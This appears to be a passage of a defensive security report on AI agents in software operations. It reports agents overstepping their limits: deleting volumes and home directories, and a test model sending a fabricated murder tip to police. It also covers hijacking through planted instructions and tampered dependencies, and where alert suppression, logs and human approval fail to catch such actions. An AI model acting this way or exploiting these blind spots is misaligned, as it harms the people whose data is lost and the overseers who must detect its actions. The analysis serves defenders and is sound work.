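The easy remedy is to suppress every alert that comes from an agent's activity. Suppose the 200 extra alerts are all harmless and come from agents, and that 40% of intrusions now also run through an agent that a dependency or a planted instruction has taken over. Suppressing every agent alert would remove all 200 harmless alerts but also hide those intrusions. More selective suppression might remove 160 of the harmless alerts and hide a tenth of the intrusions that run through agents.

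| Situation | Harmless alerts a week | Intrusions caught a year, of 52 | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 5 | 49.4 | 16% |
| With agents, nothing suppressed | 205 | 49.4 | 0.5% |
| All alerts under agents suppressed | 5 | 29.6 | 10% |
| Selective suppression | 45 | 47.4 | 2% |

Full suppression makes the team's work look almost normal again, with about six alerts a week, one in ten of them real. But the team now misses about 22 intrusions a year, up from fewer than three, and nobody would notice from the alerts because those for the missed intrusions never appear. With selective suppression, the team has more alerts to read but catches nearly every intrusion.

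Alerts triggered by an agent are hard to dismiss safely because the agent may be harmless, run by an attacker or hijacked by one. The Hacker News points out that all three kinds of agent can read browser credentials or download files with built-in tools. It recommends narrowing the rules about downloads and odd formatting, for instance by exempting a known agent's working folder, but keeping the alerts about credentials regardless of who triggers them.

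This seems right, though exempting a known agent has a weakness. An exemption based on which program acted doesn't check whether the action was authorised, so it also covers the actions of a hijacked copy of Claude Code.

Users already write such exemptions. *FP*, a user's post on the forum of the security company Rapid7, reports that Claude Code set off a false high-priority alert by checking which versions of Python were installed. The check contained a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any characters, and the rule looks for wildcards because attackers use them to disguise command names. The user exempted commands with a marker that Claude Code adds to those it runs.

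The exemption switches off only one rule, so it probably weakens detection only a little. The user considered also requiring that Claude Code had started the command, which would have narrowed the exemption, but decided that the marker was enough and had carried no risk so far. The absence of risk is hard to confirm, because the rule would not have raised an alert for anything the exemption hid.

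### A case that analysts left open

In July 2026, analysts at the security company Elastic followed a series of alerts on one developer's Mac. Elastic's software had been raising alerts there since July 20, when it classed several network programs as malicious, a label that commercial programs of this kind sometimes attract. On July 23, Claude Code was running with settings that reduced the number of approval prompts, and command shells beneath it did the following:

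- They logged in to a web application at a temporary public address and fetched a summary of spending.
- They opened a tunnel, which gives a program on a laptop a public web address without any change to the firewall.
- They installed items that restarted the tunnel after a logout or reboot, along with a watchdog that kept checking whether the public address worked.

All of this could be the work of an intruder who wanted lasting access to the laptop. The session sent a username and password to an anonymous-looking address, and its repeated checks resembled those of malware contacting its operator. A status message in Cyrillic made the session look more foreign, though that is poor evidence because many developers write in Cyrillic.

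But the tunnels belonged to well-known free services, and the application looked like a dashboard for advertising costs. A developer who asked Claude Code for remote access to a dashboard might produce the same records. Elastic's analysts thought the evidence fitted both explanations and did not choose between them.

#### What would decide it

Elastic's software had not captured the full command that opened the tunnel, so the analysts reconstructed a typical one. The session had also thrown away the application's replies during the login checks. Most importantly, the alerts contained the commands but not the developer's request.

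The quickest way to find out would be to phone the developer and ask who built the dashboard and who wanted it online. A call would be safer than email or chat, because an intruder on the laptop might answer those. If the developer knew nothing about the dashboard, an intrusion would be the much more likely explanation. If the developer recognised it, the Claude Code session transcript should contain a matching request at the right time. The application's access records might then show whether anyone else had logged in.

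Even if the activity was innocent, it needed some response, because a private application was open to the internet and its password was visible in the command records. Closing the tunnel while someone phones the developer would cause little disruption. Elastic advises analysts not to close such alerts automatically just because Claude or Cursor started the programs, and to record both explanations when the evidence supports both.

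Two smaller findings show why the target of an action matters. On the same Mac, a command under Claude Code printed Claude Code's own login token from the system's password store, which its documentation describes as normal. On another machine, Elastic's software blocked a Cursor session that tried to extract decrypted passwords and filter them for tokens to other work tools. A rule that checked only whether an agent read the password store would treat both cases alike.

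### Whose name is in the log

Most logs identify an account, and a coding agent normally runs under the account of the developer using it. The log in the Rapid7 post listed the developer as the user, but it also recorded that Claude Code had started the command. An investigator with access to that computer could therefore tell the agent's actions from the developer's.

A service outside the shared host has less information for telling an agent's actions from an intruder's. The source-control system, for example, records the developer's name whether a change came from the coding agent, the developer or a thief with a copied token.

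Host records can also fail to show that an agent was responsible for a program. Elastic found that Claude Code rarely ran the important programs itself. It started a shell, which started them, so the analysts had to trace the programs back through the shell to the agent. This doesn't work if an agent sets a program to start automatically, because the operating system then starts it. One of the tunnel programs on the developer's Mac first appeared under a shell and later also under the system's own launcher, and the later record alone would not show the agent.

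#### Accounts that several programs use

Shared service accounts make attribution harder still. If the "ci" account alters a file on the example server during the night, the change could have come from any of the three teams' builds, a dependency that one of them installed, or an agent in one of the workflows. The investigator could compare the time of the change with the runner's list of jobs, but that only works if a single job was running. If a build had left a program behind on the server, the change might not have come from any job on the list.

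Saltzer and Schroeder point out that least privilege makes misuse easier to investigate. If only one program can delete volumes, an investigator looking into a deleted volume has to consider only that program and anyone who could have taken it over. Giving agents separate identities would narrow the search in the same way, but it would not show what anyone had asked an agent to do.

#### A command without its request

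Even a log that identifies the right agent may leave out the request. Consider three ways in which the remediation agent might come to delete a volume called "test-old":

| What the agent received | What the log shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's request to delete "test-old" | "ops" deleted "test-old" | Authorised and intended |
| An alert that the disk was full | "ops" deleted "test-old" | Authorised, but perhaps a mistake |
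| A planted instruction in an error message | "ops" deleted "test-old" | An attack |

An investigator can often learn why a fixed script acted by reading the script, but to learn why a model acted, the investigator needs the transcript, including the alerts, files and messages the model received.

An intruder who controls the agent's account can edit or delete any transcript stored under it. A copy on a separate system, where the agent can add entries but not change them, would be better evidence. Investigators should also rely on what the model received and did at the time rather than on explanations it wrote afterward, such as the one in the PocketOS case.

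### The missing season of The Challenge

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a new season of the reality competition The Challenge because the edited episodes had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. The raw footage survived, but the backup of the edit had failed, and TV4 moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027.

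TV4's account changed during the day. TV4 first said it knew nothing of an AI agent, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said this was not a case of an agent acting independently. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its inquiry had traced the loss to the "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

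Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that Lindqvist made her denial before the inquiry, when she also said it was unclear what had happened. Digital Trends reports that she did not completely rule out AI. That account fits her early statement, which allows that an agent could have followed a person's instructions, but not her later one, which directly contradicts Aftonbladet.

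Everyone agrees that the edit is gone and the backup didn't work, but who deleted it is disputed. "Human factor" could still involve an agent, since giving an agent too much access is also a human mistake, and Amazon described the Kiro outage as user error on similar grounds. But TV4 did say "not AI", and it has at least carried out an inquiry, while Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. Outsiders can't check either version because TV4 has kept the details private, so the case shouldn't count as a confirmed deletion by an agent.

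Even if TV4 published the server's log, it might not show who or what deleted the files. If Mastiff had created a separate account for an agent, the log would show whether that account deleted them. But if an agent had used an editor's login, the log would name the editor, and even an honest inquiry that relied only on the log would wrongly blame that person. Investigators would also need the agent's transcript, if there was an agent.

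### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Early accounts can also miss an AI tool's part in an attack. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A day later, Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that there was no sign AI had been used, noting that no keys had leaked and that Binance's own systems had signed the withdrawals.

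Four days after that article, Binance reported that the attackers had used one of its internal AI tools. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the sequence:

1. In June, an engineer who was trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
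2. In September, attackers posing as recruiters persuaded another employee to download a coding assignment that infected a work computer.
3. On October 20, the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices. On one of them they found permission to deploy containers.
4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and start the theft.

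Binance's endpoint detection did not recognise the September malware, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. The attackers then used the company's own tools, credentials and permissions. Deploying a container is an ordinary task for an engineer with permission, so a log of the deployment alone might not have looked alarming. Binance has not said which alerts, if any, its staff saw during those nine days.

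#### What is still private

The reports don't identify the AI tool or describe its permissions. They don't say whether the attackers gave it instructions, exploited a flaw in its code or used its existing access to the other computers. ITPro refers to a flaw in the tool, but quotes Binance as saying only "compromised internal AI tooling". The reports don't establish that this was a case of prompt injection, or even that a language model chose any of the harmful actions.

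News outlets also differ over what the attackers gained through the tool. ITPro writes that they took over the engineers' wallets, while The Block refers to the engineers' devices. The Block's version makes more sense, because the attackers then had to find a deployment permission and use stolen credentials before they could take any money.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the new element in the attack. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, a summary of a Jerusalem Post article, he says that nothing else in the attack needed a language model, including the fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions. His account fits the published sequence of events. It also means that an investigator looking only for unusual AI activity would have missed most of the attack.

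The public evidence makes it fairly clear what happened and what the attackers intended, but only partly clear who did it. The FBI blames a North Korean group, North Korea denies the accusation, and nobody outside the investigation can tell how much of the work on October 20 the AI tool did and how much the attackers did themselves.

### A false tip that looked like spam

An agent's action can also escape notice because it looks like something too common to investigate. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website to send a tip claiming to have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running the model through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip mentioned a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

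The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that officials did not explain why it was flagged. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

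Treating the tip as spam protected the investigation, but it also hid the fact that an AI company's automated test was sending made-up evidence to the police. A spam flag only determines how a message is handled, and staff have little reason to ask who sent it. If Claude had submitted fifty such tips, the filter might have caught every one without anyone learning why they were arriving. Suppressed alerts create a similar problem for security teams.

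Anthropic could answer the questions the police could not. It had instructed Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. Whether the action was authorised therefore depends on whether a false murder tip counts as destructive, and a sensible person would say it does. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change its view.

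This seems a fair reading, though Anthropic was judging its own model from a transcript that outsiders haven't seen. Even if the reading is right, a detective could still have spent a week looking for the person in the tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three other intrusions into real organisations, which the company had also found by reviewing transcripts of its tests. The January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 became public only in September. In these cases the transcripts recorded what the models had done, but nobody had examined them closely enough at the time.

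The police had much less information. Claude had left the form's optional name and contact fields blank, and the department did not know it had received a false tip from an AI model until Anthropic told them.

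## What limits the damage and how well it works

A good backup would let the company restore a volume that "ops" deleted by mistake, but it would not stop someone who had stolen the publishing token. Every ordinary safeguard has gaps like this, so a company needs several and has to decide which are worth the money and effort.

### Separate identities

If each agent has its own account and credentials, a company can see which agent acted and cut it off without locking anyone else out. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends a registry of approved agents, so that services refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. This would block keys left behind by agents nobody runs any more, provided somebody keeps the registry up to date.

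Separate accounts reduce an agent's reach only if they have different permissions. Splitting "ci" into three accounts would keep an intruder in one team's builds out of the other two teams' builds, as long as the container service no longer ran as root. The split wouldn't stop a hijacked or mistaken agent from using its own permissions. The main drawback is that somebody has to set up and review each new account.

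### Short-lived credentials and disposable runners

Short-lived credentials protect well against thieves who copy a token and use it days later, as in the second wave of the Nx attack, but less well against an attacker whose code is already running inside a job that is allowed to request those credentials.

This happened to TanStack in May 2026. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers poisoned a build cache and read a token from the runner's memory. They exchanged this token, which proved the job's identity, for a short-lived publishing credential, so they didn't need to steal an npm token. The malicious packages had valid provenance, a signed record of how a package was built, because the project's own pipeline had published them.

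A similar attack in August began with keyv, a package with 154 million weekly downloads. According to OpenNET's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов*, the attackers published a malicious version through npm's trusted publishing, again with valid provenance. The malware searched infected machines for npm tokens and used them to publish more malicious versions, 2,212 in all, across 444 packages. Trusted publishing didn't prevent the first release, but tokens stored on other machines probably accounted for much of the spread.

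A team can reduce this risk by letting only a separate, final job request the publishing credential and by keeping dependencies' code out of that job. The final job would still publish whatever the earlier jobs built, including anything an attacker had added.

Discarding a runner after each job removes any programs and altered files the job left behind. On the example server, this would stop one team's build from leaving something for the next team's build to run. It would not have prevented the TanStack attack, because the cache outlasts the runner and the attackers took the token while the job was still running. Disposable runners also have to download their tools again for every job. Teams often use a shared cache to avoid the delay, which reopens the route the attackers used.

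### Isolation from the host

A virtual machine, container or sandbox can keep other accounts' files and credentials out of an agent's reach, whatever commands the agent runs. Written rules for the agent are weaker because they work only if the model follows them.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents against limits involving a service that refused them, a destructive way to finish the task, a planted instruction and a planted package. OpenCode with a DeepSeek model accounted for most of the runs in which an agent reached or crossed a limit. Each agent had only 15 runs per limit, which is too few to rank the agents reliably. But the results suggest that a company relying on its agents' restraint could lose some protection just by changing models.

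Isolation doesn't protect whatever the agent needs inside the isolated environment. If the coding agent on the example server works in a virtual machine but has the developer's source-control token, it can still submit a harmful change. Isolation also takes extra memory and disk space, and somebody has to decide which network addresses the agent may contact.

### Delayed and pinned updates

Attackers who compromise a popular package usually have only a few hours before somebody notices. The Nx, LiteLLM, Cline and Claude Code extension releases described earlier were all available for less than twelve hours. A rule against installing releases less than a day old would have blocked all four, if the installation tool had supported it.

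Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) makes the same case with axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million weekly downloads. Researchers discovered the malicious versions about three hours after release. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which gave the attackers less than a week.

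Delays do less against obscure packages. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages published since August 2023. A week's delay wouldn't help with a package that stays up for years. But 40,000 downloads over three years is very little compared with axios. In a Databricks study of about 5,400 malicious npm packages, legitimate packages that attackers had taken over made up 7% of the total but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026). Many people watch these packages, so delays work best on the packages that pose most of the danger.

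#### How widely teams use delays

GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates to a project, has offered a delay since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had used it by the end of April 2026, usually set to seven days. The study didn't measure how many attacks the delay prevents.

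Defaults have changed since then. The installation tool pnpm has refused package versions less than 24 hours old since its April release, according to blog.stephane-robert.info, while npm's equivalent stays off unless the user turns it on. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's July announcement that Dependabot now waits by default too. The new defaults probably matter more than advice, since most teams never change a default.

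#### What a delay costs

Delaying new versions holds back fixes as well as attacks. If a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, waiting a week is more dangerous than installing it right away, so a company needs an exception for urgent fixes and someone to decide which fixes are urgent.

Waiting to install new package versions would help less if everyone did it, but it would still help, and a company that waits is no worse off if others don't. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that delays work only because other people install the new version first and get hacked, so if everybody waited seven days, nobody would notice the problem until the eighth. But security companies also scan new packages without relying on victims, and a scanner flagged the Nx malware. Scanners find some attacks much more easily than others, though. Datadog warns that malicious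 code takes longer to discover if it doesn't run on installation, and that patient attackers may learn to wait.

Pinning protects against moved tags like Trivy's, but the team has to update its pins by hand or with a tool like Dependabot. A pin to a malicious version also keeps that version in place, so a delay and a pin work better together.

Blocking install scripts stops some of the attacks that get past both. GitHub says npm 12 also blocks the "prepare" scripts of dependencies fetched directly from a source-control repository, the kind of script that carried the TanStack malware. TanStack's pipeline would still have published the malicious versions, but the script would not have run for people who installed them with npm 12's defaults.

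### Google's separation of diagnosis from execution

A remediation agent can be much safer if the program that works out what is wrong has no power to change anything. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe how Google does this with a diagnosing agent called AI Operator and a gateway called Actus. A repair goes roughly as follows:

1. AI Operator receives an alert, investigates several possible causes in parallel and chooses a repair.
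2. It sends the proposal to Actus, which offers a fixed menu of repairs, such as moving traffic away from a group of machines or adding capacity.
3. Actus turns the proposal into an exact plan and tests it in a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything.
4. Actus also checks that the repair relates to an open incident and doesn't clash with other work in progress.
5. If the risk looks high or the system is behaving unusually, Actus sends the plan to an engineer for approval. Otherwise it can carry out repairs for minor incidents by itself.
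6. AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again.

Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every repair in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval. Google's agents have their own identities and receive access only when they need it. No tool they use should be able to take down production on its own, whether a person or an agent is using it.

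Google hasn't published enough to show how well this works. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but don't give the share of repairs that were wrong or harmful. The gains they measured came from tools that help people investigate. An AI-written hypothesis about the cause reduced the average time to contain an incident by 10%, and dashboards that gather the evidence reduced it by about 44% for the incidents they support. So a company could get a substantial part of the benefit while giving its agent only read access.

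#### What each check would catch

A fixed menu is the most useful of these controls on the example server. If "ops" could only restart services and delete temporary files, it couldn't delete anyone's volumes, even if it misdiagnosed the full disk. However, a fixed menu also prevents the agent from making unusual repairs, such as restoring the firewall rule in Takayama's test.

A dry run catches a repair that would do something other than what the agent planned. When Google's engineer meant to erase one rack, a dry run would have listed nearly every machine in the network. But a dry run can't catch a plan that is wrong about what the target is for. On the example server, it would report that three unused volumes would be deleted, as the agent planned. Google's check for an open incident wouldn't help either, because the disk really is full.

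Gradual rollout limits how far a mistake spreads. Suppose the company repairs one of its forty servers, waits half an hour, repairs four more, waits another half hour, and then repairs the rest. If users complain during the first wait, the company can stop with one server affected instead of forty. The waits also delay a correct repair to the last servers by an hour, which may be too long in a serious outage. Gradual rollout doesn't help when a single action can cause the harm, as at PocketOS.

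### Bounded repairs in Microsoft's network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system with similar limits that repairs routers, switches and other equipment in Microsoft Azure's network. The system divides the work among four agents, which classify the fault, plan the repair, carry it out and check the result.

Before each repair, the system checks which services would suffer if the repair failed and whether there is enough spare equipment to cover for the device. It blocks repairs that could affect too much and passes them to a person. It saves a device's settings before changing them and restores them automatically if the device gets worse. If the agents fail too often with one kind of fault, they lose some of their authority to handle that kind of fault.

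Malik reports that the system resolved over 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It made an unnecessary repair in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these repairs affected customers.

These are the most encouraging results available from a live system, but Malik works for Azure and doesn't say how many repairs the percentages cover. A record with no serious harm is much stronger evidence after 100,000 repairs than after 100. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. In the earlier example of a permanently lost database, the rate of such mistakes had to be below about one in 1,700 repairs. Showing that would take about 5,100 repairs without a loss.

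The system's rules also require every action to be reversible, so its good record is weak evidence about irreversible actions. A router's saved settings are easy to restore, but a deleted volume can be restored only if there is a copy that the agent hasn't also deleted.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

Of these safeguards, only backups help after the others have failed. PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept copies elsewhere. @IT describes a December 2025 case in which a developer asked Claude Code to tidy up an old repository and it permanently deleted the whole home directory, including saved passwords.

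The agent's account must have no permission to delete or overwrite the backups, and neither should any account it can take over. On the example server, "ci" can become root through the container service, so root shouldn't have that permission either. The backups therefore need to be on another system, with credentials that aren't on the server.

Staff also need to practise restoring backups. The production company for The Challenge had a backup of the edited season, but the backup failed. Protected backups take up storage and make it harder to delete personal data when the law requires it. They also don't include changes made since the last copy, and they can't undo a theft.

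### Human approval

Many of these systems leave the hardest decisions to a person, so their safety depends heavily on whether that person notices when an agent asks to do something dangerous.

#### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tested this in 2026 with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

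Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the dangerous command. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same.

The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. Both stopped another 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%, so under these conditions the human reviewer added almost nothing.

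Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results when announcing that auto mode would become the default, which is a reason to check what they leave out. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. The commands used to score auto mode were also clearly dangerous, and a classifier may catch those more easily than commands that are harmful only because of the circumstances.

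Some evidence suggests that auto mode does much worse on actions that are less obviously dangerous. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of an earlier version with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks varied in how many things a command could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 22 of the 111 that were fine. Anthropic has since improved the classifier, so the miss rate may now be much lower. But a remediation agent deleting the wrong volume is more like these tasks than like a command any expert would recognise as dangerous.

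#### Whether it carries over to production changes

Unlike a tester clicking through dozens of prompts, an engineer who approves two changes a week to a live system knows the system, will have to deal with any outage, and isn't tired of prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people think harder about larger decisions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

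The 13.6% therefore probably understates how well such an engineer would do. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. High stakes may not be enough to make people careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. For six of seven kinds of action, the 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than the others did.

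In the same survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. Volunteers described their own habits, so the survey can't measure how many dangerous actions they missed.

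Rare approval requests seem worth keeping for production changes, provided the engineer sees more than the agent's own explanation. An engineer is likely to approve a request to delete "three unused volumes", but has more reason to hesitate if the request lists each volume's owner, when a program last wrote to it and whether a backup exists. A good test would slip harmless but wrong repairs into real approval queues and count how many engineers caught them. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the survey did this.

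#### Amazon's peer-review rule

After the Cost Explorer outage in December 2025, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Decoder reports that the new safeguards also included staff training.

As Amazon words it, the rule covers access rather than individual commands. A colleague who reviews access once is less likely to get tired than one who reviews every command, and could also notice that a role is too broad, which was Amazon's own explanation for the outage. But once the access exists, an agent could use it for many actions that nobody has reviewed.

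The rule is hard to judge further because Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access, as The Stack notes. An engineer could obtain reviewed access and then start an agent that inherits it. Amazon has published no results. Kyler Middleton, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, would go further and generally bar engineers from running commands in production.

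### The Five Eyes guidance

The most cautious official advice comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate in May 2026, they advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

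One account of privilege risks describes an agent that approves purchases. For convenience, a company gives the agent access to finances, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at installation. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action was taken under the agent's trusted identity.

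The agencies also warn that companies may be unable to hold anyone accountable when several agents share a task. If one agent plans, another gathers information and a third acts, evidence of what caused a mistake may be scattered across several long and repetitive logs. The agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to their own logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. They want just-in-time credentials for powerful actions, and they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve.

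Many organisations already use agents for more than low-risk tasks. According to the opening of the guidance itself, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". AWS, Google and Microsoft all have agents that can change live systems. Advice against deploying such agents may be of little use to a company that has already done so.

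The cases of deleted data support the agencies' rule that agents should do only low-risk work, and widespread disregard for the rule doesn't show that it is wrong. The rule is rather blunt, though, because risk depends on an agent's permissions as well as its task. While freeing disk space, a seemingly low-risk job, "ops" could destroy three teams' data. An agent working in production may be safer if it can only restart one live service and a person can stop it. Most of the agencies' detailed advice on credentials and approval would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work, so that advice fits this view better than the rule does.

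### The safeguards on the example server

Suppose three things go wrong on the example server. A build running as "ci" installs a compromised dependency. The agent that sorts incoming issues, which also runs as "ci", follows instructions in a stranger's text. "ops" deletes volumes that a team still needs.

The company should first remove the "ops" account's permission to delete volumes, which takes almost no work. Next, it should delay updates by a few days and move the publishing token to where ordinary builds can't access it. Moving the issue-sorting agent to a disposable virtual machine, where its only credential is a token for labelling issues, takes more work but removes most of what a stranger could gain.

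| Safeguard | Bad dependency | Planted instruction | Mistaken repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Protects the other teams' builds if "ci" is split and can't become root | Keeps the agent away from the builds, on the same conditions | Shows which agent did it, but doesn't prevent it |
| Short-lived credentials | Leave less to steal, unless the job can request more | The same | Prevent it if the permission to delete has expired |
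| Runners discarded after each job | Remove leftover programs, but don't recover stolen tokens | The same | No effect |
| Isolation from the host | Protects other accounts' files and tokens | The same | Little effect if "ops" may still delete volumes |
| Delayed and pinned updates | Avoid most short-lived attacks | Help only if the text asks for a new package | No effect |
| Fixed menu of actions | No effect | Could limit the agent to applying labels | Prevents it if deleting volumes isn't on the menu |
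| Trial run | Little effect | Little effect | Shows which volumes would go, but not who needs them |
| Gradual rollout | Limits how many servers get the bad version | No effect | Limits the loss to the first server |
| Backups the agent can't delete | Restore altered files, but not secrecy | The same | Restore the data up to the last copy |
| Human approval | Little effect, since installation rarely needs it | May stop an obviously dangerous command | May stop it if the engineer checks who uses the volumes |
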